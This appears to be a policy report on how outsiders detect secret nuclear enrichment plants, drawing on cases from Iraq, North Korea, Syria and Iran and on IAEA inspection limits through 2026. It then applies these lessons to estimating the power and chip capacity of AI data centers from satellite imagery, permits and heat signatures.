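In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuge rotors and that Iraq had therefore restarted its nuclear weapons program. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes had the wrong dimensions for a practical rotor, including walls that were too thick, and they matched tubes Iraq already used in an 81-millimeter artillery rocket. Houston Wood, one of the skeptics, later wrote the 2008 article on centrifuges with Glaser and Kemp.

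Most American agencies nevertheless judged in an October 2002 estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The Department of Energy doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges but agreed on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding the program. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council, using informants, intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and the tubes, all of which seemed to support the same conclusion.

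IAEA inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and could check the tubes against rocket factories and purchase records. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for centrifuges. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991 and had most likely bought the tubes for rockets.

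Orders for strong aluminum misled analysts about Iraq but correctly pointed to enrichment in North Korea. The difference was that Iraq had a known rocket that used exactly the kind of tube it ordered, so it had a non-nuclear reason to buy them. Analysts who set this reason aside found the purchase much more alarming than they should have.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Work began | Outsiders found it | First cue described in public | Stage at that point |
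|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, calutrons | Early 1980s | 1990–1991 | Dust on freed hostages' clothes | Enriching small amounts |
| Libya, centrifuges | Mid-1990s | About 2000 | Khan's supply network | First imported machines |
| Natanz | About 2000 | About the end of 2001 | Reconnaissance images and purchases | Under construction |
| Al-Kibar, reactor | About 2001 | Building by 2006, purpose in 2007 | Signs of North Korean help, then imagery | Nearly complete |
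| Kangson | About 2002 | Known to the US by about 2008, public in 2018 | Not disclosed | Running, by American accounts |
| Fordow | 2006 or 2007 | Site in 2006, purpose by 2009 | Anti-aircraft battery | No centrifuges installed |
| Yongbyon, first hall | 2009 | 2010 | North Korea showed it to a visitor | 2,000 centrifuges, said to be running |
| Yongbyon, second hall | December 2024 | By June 2025 | Satellite images | Outer building complete |
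| Iraq, 2002–2003 | No plant existed | False alarm | Purchase of aluminum tubes | None |

Five of the eight real projects came to light before they could have made any bomb material: Libya, Natanz, al-Kibar, Fordow and the second hall at Yongbyon. Iraq had enriched uranium by the time its project was discovered, but far less than one SQ. Kangson is the clearest late find. On the American account, it had been running for several years before the US government knew about it and for about 15 before the public did. The first Yongbyon hall is hard to classify because it was new when Hecker saw it, but North Korea could have kept it secret for longer.

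Most of the starting dates refer to a building rather than the program behind it, which makes detection look faster than it was. Iran told the IAEA that it received its first centrifuge blueprints and parts in 1987. The public learned of its enrichment work 15 years later, when Natanz itself was only about two years old.

North Korea, like Iran, continued after being exposed, finishing its second hall at Yongbyon about a year after Grossi drew attention to it. The plants in Libya and Syria never ran, because Libya gave up its program and Israel bombed Syria's reactor.

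### The plants that are not in the table

Two attempts at a systematic count do not give detection times. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012 and marks those that a state may have built in secret. It records each plant's process, its purpose and when it was built and ran, but not when outsiders discovered it. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count four clear clandestine efforts uncovered since 1991 and assume a detection probability of about 90%.

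Cases like these cannot show how likely a hidden plant is to be found, because no list includes the plants that nobody has found. If each hidden plant has a chance p of discovery, there are on average (1 − p)/p undiscovered plants for each discovered one. If p is 90%, four finds suggest about 0.4 missed plants, which most likely means none. If p is 50%, four finds suggest four missed plants, and if p is 25%, they suggest twelve.

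The delays in the table are biased for a similar reason. A hall begun in 2022 can appear there only if somebody found it within four years, so recent entries will tend to be quick finds. A table compiled from public sources in 2008 would have left out Kangson and made intelligence services look more effective.

Baker writes that the strongest system of nuclear safeguards, which includes the Additional Protocol, has had no known major failures. He also finds that the earlier, weaker system repeatedly missed undeclared plants, but that the states involved abandoned their weapons programs or were discovered by others before they produced a weapon. This record is encouraging. Some failures may still be undiscovered, but that is less of a concern if states eventually test their bombs, since a test is hard to hide.

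But South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s without a nuclear test. It had not yet joined the NPT, so it had no duty to report its enrichment plant, and Baker's count excludes the plant. Other governments had suspected a weapons program, but South Africa confirmed it only in March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built the bombs and already dismantled them.

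### One plant among 10,000 buildings

Simple arithmetic can describe the problem behind both Iraq's tubes and the unknown location of North Korea's plant. The table compares two uses of the earlier hypothetical test, which catches 90% of plants and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings. In the first, the test is used on 10,000 buildings, one of which holds a plant. In the second, it is used on only 20 buildings that an independent cue has picked out, including the one with the plant.

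| | All 10,000 buildings | 20 buildings after a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Real plants flagged, on average | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Other buildings flagged, on average | 9,999 × 1% ≈ 100 | 19 × 1% = 0.19 |
| All buildings flagged | about 101 | about 1.1 |
| Chance that a flagged building is real | 0.9% | 83% |

The test is equally good in both columns. What changes is the number of innocent buildings that can set it off.

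Odds make it easier to see how much each piece of evidence contributes. A flag is 90 times as likely at a real plant as at another building (90% divided by 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 90. Without a cue, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 1 to 111. With the cue, they start at 1 to 19 and rise to 90 to 19. By narrowing the list, the cue improved the odds by a factor of more than 500, so it contributed more than the test.

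A second test of the same quality, with errors unrelated to the first test's, could partly replace the cue. Applied to the 101 flagged buildings, it would flag about one ordinary building, plus the real plant if neither test had missed it, so a building flagged twice would have about a 45% chance of being the plant. A third such test would raise this to nearly 99%. But each test misses one plant in ten, so the chance that all three would flag the real plant is only 73%.

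A cue can also be wrong. If the shortlist of 20 has only an even chance of containing the plant, a flagged building on it is real about 70% of the time, which is still very good. But the search finds the plant only 45% of the time, and inspectors who find nothing may conclude that there was nothing to find. In 2003, the three suspected sites in North Korea named in press reports would have been such a list.

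The tube order did little to distinguish a centrifuge program from a rocket program. If a state with a secret centrifuge program had a 90% chance of ordering such tubes, and a state with only a rocket program had an 80% chance, the order would multiply the odds of a centrifuge program by about 1.1. Someone who had put the chance of a centrifuge program at 20% should then raise it to 22%. The CIA's analysts treated rockets as a remote possibility, which would have made the order much stronger evidence than it was.

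Multiplying the odds also works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Once analysts believed that Iraq had restarted its program, they could read other purchases, such as magnets and balancing machines, as further signs of it, although these also had ordinary industrial uses. At al-Kibar the evidence came from separate sources: satellite images from American intelligence, photographs of the reactor from a Syrian computer, and uranium particles from the IAEA's own swipes and soil samples.

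## From suspicion to proof: inspection rights and lost access

Even with a satellite image or an informant's report, IAEA inspectors can enter a building only if an agreement gives them the right and the state lets them in. Their rights depend mainly on whether the state applies an Additional Protocol.

### What the IAEA may do with a cue

The agency usually starts by asking the state for an explanation, which it can do under any safeguards agreement. Iran's changing answers about Kalaye Electric in 2003 showed how useful this is when inspectors can check the answers against samples. But asking also reveals what the agency suspects, and a state can use the time before it answers to clean up the site.

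Where a state applies an Additional Protocol, inspectors can make a visit called *complementary access*. They normally give 24 hours' written notice and state their reasons. If they are already inspecting a nuclear site, they need to give only two hours' notice to visit another building there. They can also ask to take environmental samples at a place the state has never declared, normally after giving the state a chance to answer the question that prompted the request.

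The state may cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect secrets. If it cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them some other way, such as by letting them take samples at an adjacent location. The protocol therefore gives inspectors much less access than "anywhere, anytime" inspections would.

A comprehensive safeguards agreement also allows *special inspections*, even without an Additional Protocol. The IAEA can ask for one when it considers the state's information and explanations insufficient for the agency to do its job. The IAEA and the state must then consult, and access requires the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the Board of Governors can call on it to comply without delay, and can report it to the UN Security Council if it doesn't. In February 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to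 make special inspections.

| Step | What it requires | How often the IAEA has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the state | Any safeguards agreement | Constantly |
| Complementary access | An Additional Protocol that the state applies | On the order of a hundred visits a year |
| Special inspection | A comprehensive safeguards agreement, and a judgment that the state's information is inadequate | Twice, in Romania and North Korea |

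Romania's new government invited a special inspection in 1992 to clear up an experiment from the time of the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, in which researchers had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. The IAEA has tried to impose a special inspection only on North Korea.

### North Korea, 1992–1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and inspectors visited six times over the following ten months. Their samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, but did not show whether the total was grams or kilograms.

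The reprocessing waste could have settled that. Most of the fuel's fission products end up in the waste, so analysts can estimate from its amount and contents how much fuel the plant dissolved and how much plutonium came out. American satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste stores near the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. North Korea had covered one with earth and planted over it. The other was a building, and North Korea had buried its lower floor. The government said both sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear program.

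Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, asked for a special inspection of the two sites on 9 February 1993, and North Korea refused. On 22 February the agency showed the American images to the Board in a closed session. Three days later the Board gave North Korea a month to grant access. North Korea instead announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

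Inspectors never got the access they had asked for. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production and the United States promised to arrange the construction of two power reactors. The deal put off the dispute over the waste sites until construction was well advanced, but it never got that far. American intelligence estimated that the undeclared plutonium might be enough for one or two bombs. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

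The images and samples convinced the Board, but they could not show how much plutonium there was, and demanding the inspection did not get inspectors into the buildings. It is debatable whether the demand was a mistake, since it pushed North Korea toward leaving the treaty, but the crisis also led to an eight-year freeze at Yongbyon.

The experience probably made later directors general more cautious. When Syria refused further visits after the bombing of al-Kibar, American officials suggested a special inspection, but the IAEA did not ask for one. In June 2011 the Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

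### The problem with other states' intelligence

North Korea objected that the agency was relying on images from the United States, an enemy with which it had only an armistice. Other accused states have since made similar complaints. The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, encourages members to pass on information they think would help the agency, and the cases of Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea suggest that it would have found much less without this information. But the states that supply the most intelligence also have their own interests.

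Some of the intelligence that states give the IAEA is wrong. In February 2003 the United States gave the agency forged papers about uranium from Niger, and agency staff exposed them within weeks by comparing the letterheads, names and signatures with genuine correspondence.

Accurate intelligence can also be selective, because the supplier decides what to share and when. ElBaradei criticized the United States for telling the IAEA about al-Kibar only after Israel had destroyed it, and Israel for bombing it before inspectors could inspect the site.

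Cooperation with intelligence services can also damage an inspectorate. In the 1990s a UN commission called UNSCOM searched for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear one. Iraq accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying. In early 1999 it emerged that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover for eavesdropping on Iraq, and the UN replaced the commission later that year. Iranian officials have accused the IAEA of leaking the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. The agency denies leaking them.

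The IAEA's policy is to check every tip. Its analysts compare each one with inspection results, commercial satellite images, trade records and scientific papers, and then question the state. In November 2011 the agency published an account of suspected nuclear weapons research in Iran, based partly on information from more than ten member states. It judged the information credible overall because the technical details, people and dates were consistent across many sources, including some the agency had found itself.

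Agreement among sources is weaker evidence if several governments are repeating the same original report, and outsiders cannot check whether that is happening. Iran said much of the material was forged and complained that it had to answer documents it could not keep or examine properly. The IAEA acknowledged in 2008 that the governments that supplied the documents had not allowed it to give Iran copies. Iran could not fairly rebut documents it had not seen, but governments will stop sharing documents if doing so exposes their informants.

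Inspectors can avoid much of this dilemma by collecting their own evidence. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive about Iran's past weapons work from a Tehran warehouse, and Israel gave the IAEA access to it. In January 2020 the agency asked for complementary access to two undeclared places, a procedure that is supposed to take 24 hours. Iran refused, saying it had no duty to respond to allegations about past activities. The Board passed a resolution in June, and the two sides reached an agreement on 26 August. Inspectors took samples at one site soon afterward, more than seven months after the request, and planned to visit the other later in September, according to Crisis Group.

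Samples from both places contained particles of processed uranium, which supported the suspicion regardless of the motives of those who raised it. Iran never explained the particles to the agency's satisfaction, and they remained part of the case against Iran.

### Iran's monitoring shrinks, 2021–2025

Iran has never ratified its Additional Protocol. It applied the protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and again from January 2016 under a deal with six world powers that limited its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the protocol and the modified Code 3.1, the early-declaration rule at the center of the Fordow dispute.

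Inspectors kept visiting the declared enrichment plants, which is how they found particles enriched to 83.7% at Fordow in 2023. But they lost access to places that could reveal other plants, including the workshops where Iran makes centrifuge parts and assembles the machines. In June 2022 Iran also removed 27 of the agency's surveillance cameras.

The workshops matter because an inspector who knows how many centrifuges Iran has made can compare that number with the machines in its declared halls, and any shortfall would be a reason to look for a hidden plant. By June 2026 the IAEA had no information on Iran's centrifuge inventory, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

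On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. Inspectors planned to go on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

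### What inspectors have seen since June 2025

Inspections resumed at the Bushehr power plant at the end of August 2025. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for all the declared plants, including the bombed ones. Iran did not carry them out and declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on Iran. By the end of February 2026 inspectors had visited each undamaged facility that held nuclear material, but none of the bombed ones. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and verification stopped once more.

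| Period | What inspectors could reach |
|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Declared plants, centrifuge workshops, and other places under the Additional Protocol |
| February 2021 to 12 June 2025 | Declared plants only |
| 13 June to late August 2025 | Nothing |
| Late August 2025 to 27 February 2026 | 12 of 13 undamaged facilities at least once, and no bombed ones |
| 28 February to 31 May 2026 | Nothing |
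| 1 to 3 June 2026 | Bushehr |
| Rest of the summer of 2026 | Nothing |
| September to mid-November 2026 | Bushehr |

Access reached its low point in the summer of 2026, when Iran allowed no visits during the reporting period, as the four Western sponsors of a new Board resolution noted in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They also listed five Board meetings at which members had held back from reporting Iran to the Security Council. The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions, almost 15 months after finding non-compliance. It had reported North Korea on the same day it found non-compliance. According to *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (Liechtenstein, 2026), sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against reporting Iran, have vetoes on the Security Council.

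Iran says it cannot comply. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the bombed plants was "materially impossible" while the attacks and threats continued. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) relied on two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one on obligations that become impossible to perform and one on a fundamental change of circumstances. He said that the IAEA had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons and had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material.

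The absence of a reported diversion proves little, because inspectors who cannot measure the uranium cannot tell whether any is missing. The Board's June 2025 resolution relied partly on a clause that applies when the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place.

The safety argument is stronger, at least for damaged tunnels in wartime, but it doesn't explain the missing paperwork. The IAEA has asked for a written report on the bombed plants and their material, and has offered to examine the new plant's design documents at the AEOI's headquarters in Tehran. Iran also let inspectors into Bushehr in June, even though it had reported attacks there in March and April.

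An accurate declaration might endanger the plants in another way, because anyone who obtained it would know where to strike. This may be part of what Iran meant in February 2026, when it wrote that normal safeguards would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". Grossi replied that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

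Neither side had moved much by December. Iranian officials said after the September vote that they would accept inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Najafi answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

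### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' past operating records. The figure is therefore reliable for that day but uncertain for any later date.

At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven SQs. Most of the enrichment work is already done, so bringing one SQ of this material to 90% takes, by the SWU formula, only about 1% of the 5,000 SWU needed when starting from natural uranium. A hall for this last step could be far smaller than the ones at Natanz or Fordow, which were already hard to see from outside.

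By December 2026 the IAEA had not verified the stock for almost 18 months, against its goal of detecting a diversion within one.

Before the war, Iran stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched material was still there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not said what happened to the material.

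In February the agency had told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance. The images could not show whether the vehicles were there for repair work, routine access or an attempt to move the uranium. All the 60% material weighs about 650 kg as UF6, without its containers, so a few vehicles could carry it.

### A declared plant without an address

Iran has declared the new plant at Isfahan, which it calls the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, but the IAEA does not know exactly where it is. In February 2026 Iran said that the plant had been "subjected to" military attacks, but did not say whether it contained nuclear material.

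Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the Isfahan tunnels. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* placed it there too. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material, and that it was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let it visit the plant or see the design.

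Under the modified Code 3.1, Iran would have had to declare the plant before building it. Inspectors might then have seen the hall before the war and known what to look for afterward.

### The tunnels near Natanz

Iran has built a tunnel complex about a mile from the Natanz plant, under a mountain that American analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. Iran told the IAEA in 2020 that it planned nuclear-related work there, and it describes the site as a centrifuge factory. Western intelligence agencies suspect Iran is also building an undeclared enrichment plant there, according to *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), a brief from FDD, an American research group that favors a hard line on Iran.

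*Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso) described construction in its late stages in September 2025, with no expansion or acceleration. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reported more activity in 2026 than at any earlier point in the site's history. Workers had strengthened the tunnel entrances, paved roads and removed excavated rock. The two findings are compatible because they cover different periods.

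In September 2026, Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026) relayed a report that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain. Grossi said the same week that images showed movement around the complex but that inspectors did not know what was going on inside, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran's fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026). On 26 November, President Donald Trump said the United States had not recently observed "any real activity" in the area and would "definitely" hit the mountain if it attacked Iran again.

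According to CSIS, when reporters asked Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian about the mountain in September 2025, he said satellite images could not establish what was happening there and called for the IAEA to come and look. His government has still not let the agency in.

Analysts have also found tunnels whose purpose is still unknown. In late November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security described a new site near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, with at least four active tunnel entrances and several security checkpoints. Construction became visible in December 2025. The institute said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose, while Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thought the site could be a missile base (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). American analysts faced the same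 question about the tunnels at Fordow in 2006 and could not answer it with confidence until about 2009.

### What can replace an inspector

Satellites can replace inspectors for some jobs. The IAEA used commercial images in March 2026 to confirm damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and to the heavy water plant at Khondab. If Iran rebuilt the research reactor at Khondab, satellites could show the construction and, once the reactor was running, detect its heat. Reprocessing on the scale of a bomb program would release krypton-85 that air samplers might catch. Small reprocessing experiments would release too little to detect, so neither satellites nor air samplers can make up for the agency's lack of access to Iran's radiation-shielded laboratories.

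Centrifuge enrichment is the hardest activity for outsiders to follow. They can see a tunnel entrance, but they can't count the centrifuges behind it or measure how enriched the uranium is. They also can't show that a site is innocent, which Iran would need if the suspicions about Pickaxe Mountain were false. In early 2003, inspectors in Iraq could go to the factories and compare the aluminum tubes with real rockets. Nobody independent can make a similar check in Iran, and the main sources of intelligence on the country are the United States and Israel, which have been at war with it.

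If inspectors return, they can weigh and sample the cylinders and compare the total with the 440.9 kg in their records. If the total fell short, they would have to search the rubble and take samples to find out whether bombing had buried or scattered the material or Iran had moved it. They would have no recent total for the centrifuges, so they would need to reconstruct more than five years of production from Iran's records, purchases and stocks of parts.

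## What an AI data center shows to an outside observer

Satellites reveal little about the tunnels near Natanz because a centrifuge hall uses little power and needs little cooling. A large AI data center consists of one or more buildings full of chips designed for AI. The chips use a lot of electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat that machinery has to carry outside.

The centrifuge plant in the earlier power example, which enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year, draws 54 kW. A fairly small AI data center draws 10 MW, nearly 200 times as much. (Other estimates of the centrifuge plant's power put the ratio anywhere from about 50 to 360.) The biggest data center cataloged by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computers can draw 1,037 MW. That is about four times the heat output of a reactor making ten SQs of plutonium a year,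 and the National Academies thought a production reactor practically impossible to hide. A site the size of New Carlisle could hardly stay secret, but much smaller sites can blend in with ordinary buildings.

Analysts express a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Including its share of the server and network, an H100 draws about 1 to 1.5 kW, so 10,000 of them need roughly 10 to 15 MW.

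### Cooling, generators and power lines

Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. The table lists other signatures that outsiders use or have proposed.

| Signature | What it reveals about capacity | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
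| Cooling equipment | Power of the computers, usually within a factor of 1.4 | Some designs have no obvious fans outside |
| Backup generators | Often the site's full load | The largest sites increasingly install fewer |
| Substation | Roughly the most power the site can take from the grid | It may serve neighbors too, or stand inside a building |
| Gas turbines | Power made on site | The power plant may be elsewhere |
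| Heat | Which parts are running | Few satellites see enough detail |
| Electricity records | Power actually used | The utility has to cooperate |
| Construction | Floor area and likely opening date | Little changes once building stops |
| Permits | Planned generators and buildings | Only some governments publish them |

Analysts usually want to know a site's power first, because they can work out its computing capacity and cost from that, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. He said the cooling equipment is often the best clue. Air-cooled chillers look like long boxes with many small fans on top, while cooling towers have fewer, much larger fans. Counting the fans takes images with pixels of about 30 cm or less.

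The Federation of American Scientists, a research organization, tested how much an analyst can identify at Colossus, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company xAI has installed about 200,000 AI chips. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* identifies the main hall, three substations, gas turbines, backup generators, chillers and cooling towers in a single picture from October 2025.

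The analyst also estimated the capacity of an unlabeled substation. It was about the same size as another substation on the site, for which the local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW, so it probably had the same capacity. The utility had in fact announced that it was building a substation to supply another 150 MW. The estimate was good, but it relied on a published figure, and nobody would publish such a figure about a secret site.

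Photographs from above also settled a dispute at Memphis. By the federation's account, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but pictures taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July the authorities approved 15 permanent ones, and the October satellite image showed 12. Observers could check an AI agreement the same way if it limited something outdoors, but the chips are indoors.

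### From fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates cooling capacity with a model that it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The inputs are the type of equipment, the number and diameter of the fans, and the area that each unit covers. Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

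IT power is the power that the computers and their network equipment use. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lights. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by standard industry conversions.

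Not every site fits the model so well. The specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity could be between half and twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice the errors have been smaller. In two cases where Epoch AI learned the true capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect, and in others they fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as a figure calculated from the number of chips. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model on that reference data, which makes the close match weaker evidence of accuracy. Its broader analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

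Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When analysts treated the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as evaporative cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

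The next step, from power to chips, is a division:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the other parts of a server and the equipment that connects the servers. The formula also depends on the type of chip, which no image shows. If the company has not said what it installed, Epoch AI infers the chips from the owner's known purchases, assuming a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. The table uses Epoch AI's figures to show how much the type of chip matters.

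| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW |
| Omaha (Google) | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.19 kW |
| Colossus 2 (xAI's newer Memphis site) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW |

New Carlisle draws a quarter more power than Abilene but has a fifth less computing capacity. An analyst who knew only New Carlisle's power and assumed it had the same chips as Abilene would overestimate its capacity by 57%. Based on the range in the table, a 10 MW site with an unknown owner could have a capacity of about 8,000 to 12,000 H100-equivalents.

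Newer chips will widen that range. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the Omaha site should reach 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent. At that efficiency, 10 MW would power about 23,000 H100-equivalents. A method that finds every site above a certain power will therefore miss more and more computing as chips improve.

AI and computing researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing capacity because they could hardly show the number of chips, their type or the power they used. Epoch AI's results answer the objection about power, and partly the one about chip numbers, at large sites with known owners, but the objection about chip type still stands.

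### Construction and permits

Like a centrifuge hall, a data center is easiest to see while it is under construction. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 have pixels of 10 meters, too coarse to show a fan but fine enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Sharper images of the foundations might show how many rows of computers the hall will hold. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, which gives outsiders many chances to photograph the work. Among sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

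The federation followed a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, from May 2024 to November 2025. Khazna, the builder, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before confirmed this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. The federation concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." But the company had promised an operating data center by the third quarter of 2025 and later changed the date for the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images better.

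Images are less useful for telling whether a finished building is operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) describes four buildings that had roofs in March 2026 but were not yet confirmed to be operating. Small clues sometimes help. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* concludes that two buildings were running, based on cars at the entrances and colored smudges on many of the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were moving.

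Permits often give more detail than images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a company in the United States usually has to apply for an air quality permit. The application may list the number and size of the generators and include the building plans. The true owner may still be hard to identify, because, as Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes, companies often file under obscure holding companies, such as Wildcat LLC for Meta.

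Combining sources also reduces the error. Epoch AI used six sources to estimate the power of each building at Abilene. The sources gave figures from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. A secret site would have no company statements and probably no public permits, so an analyst would have to rely on images alone and accept a wider margin of error.

### Heat

A 10 MW data center could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. That is 5,000 watts per square meter, about 30 times Wood and colleagues' figure for a centrifuge plant and half their figure for a gaseous diffusion plant. Analysts could tell from Landsat images whether large diffusion plants were running, so heat ought to be a useful signature of data centers too. Spread over one 120-meter pixel, 10 MW comes to almost 700 watts per square meter, compared with less than 4 for a centrifuge hall. But cooling equipment carries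 off much of that heat as warm air or water vapor, so a satellite would detect only part of it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because chips give off so much heat that it is difficult to mask. The published evidence is about known sites. In December 2025 the British company SatVu, formerly Satellite Vu, released a heat image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter pixels (SatVu, 2025). The company reported that warm chillers, transformers and electrical yards distinguished the active parts of the site from the dormant ones.

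That site mines bitcoin. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* says that SatVu did not name the facility, but that Rockdale is home to a 700 MW mine owned by Riot Platforms. The image was probably taken in 2023, since HotSat-1 failed that December. Observers can use heat images like this one to see whether a finished site is running, which ordinary photographs often don't show. But they can't distinguish an AI data center from a bitcoin mine by heat alone.

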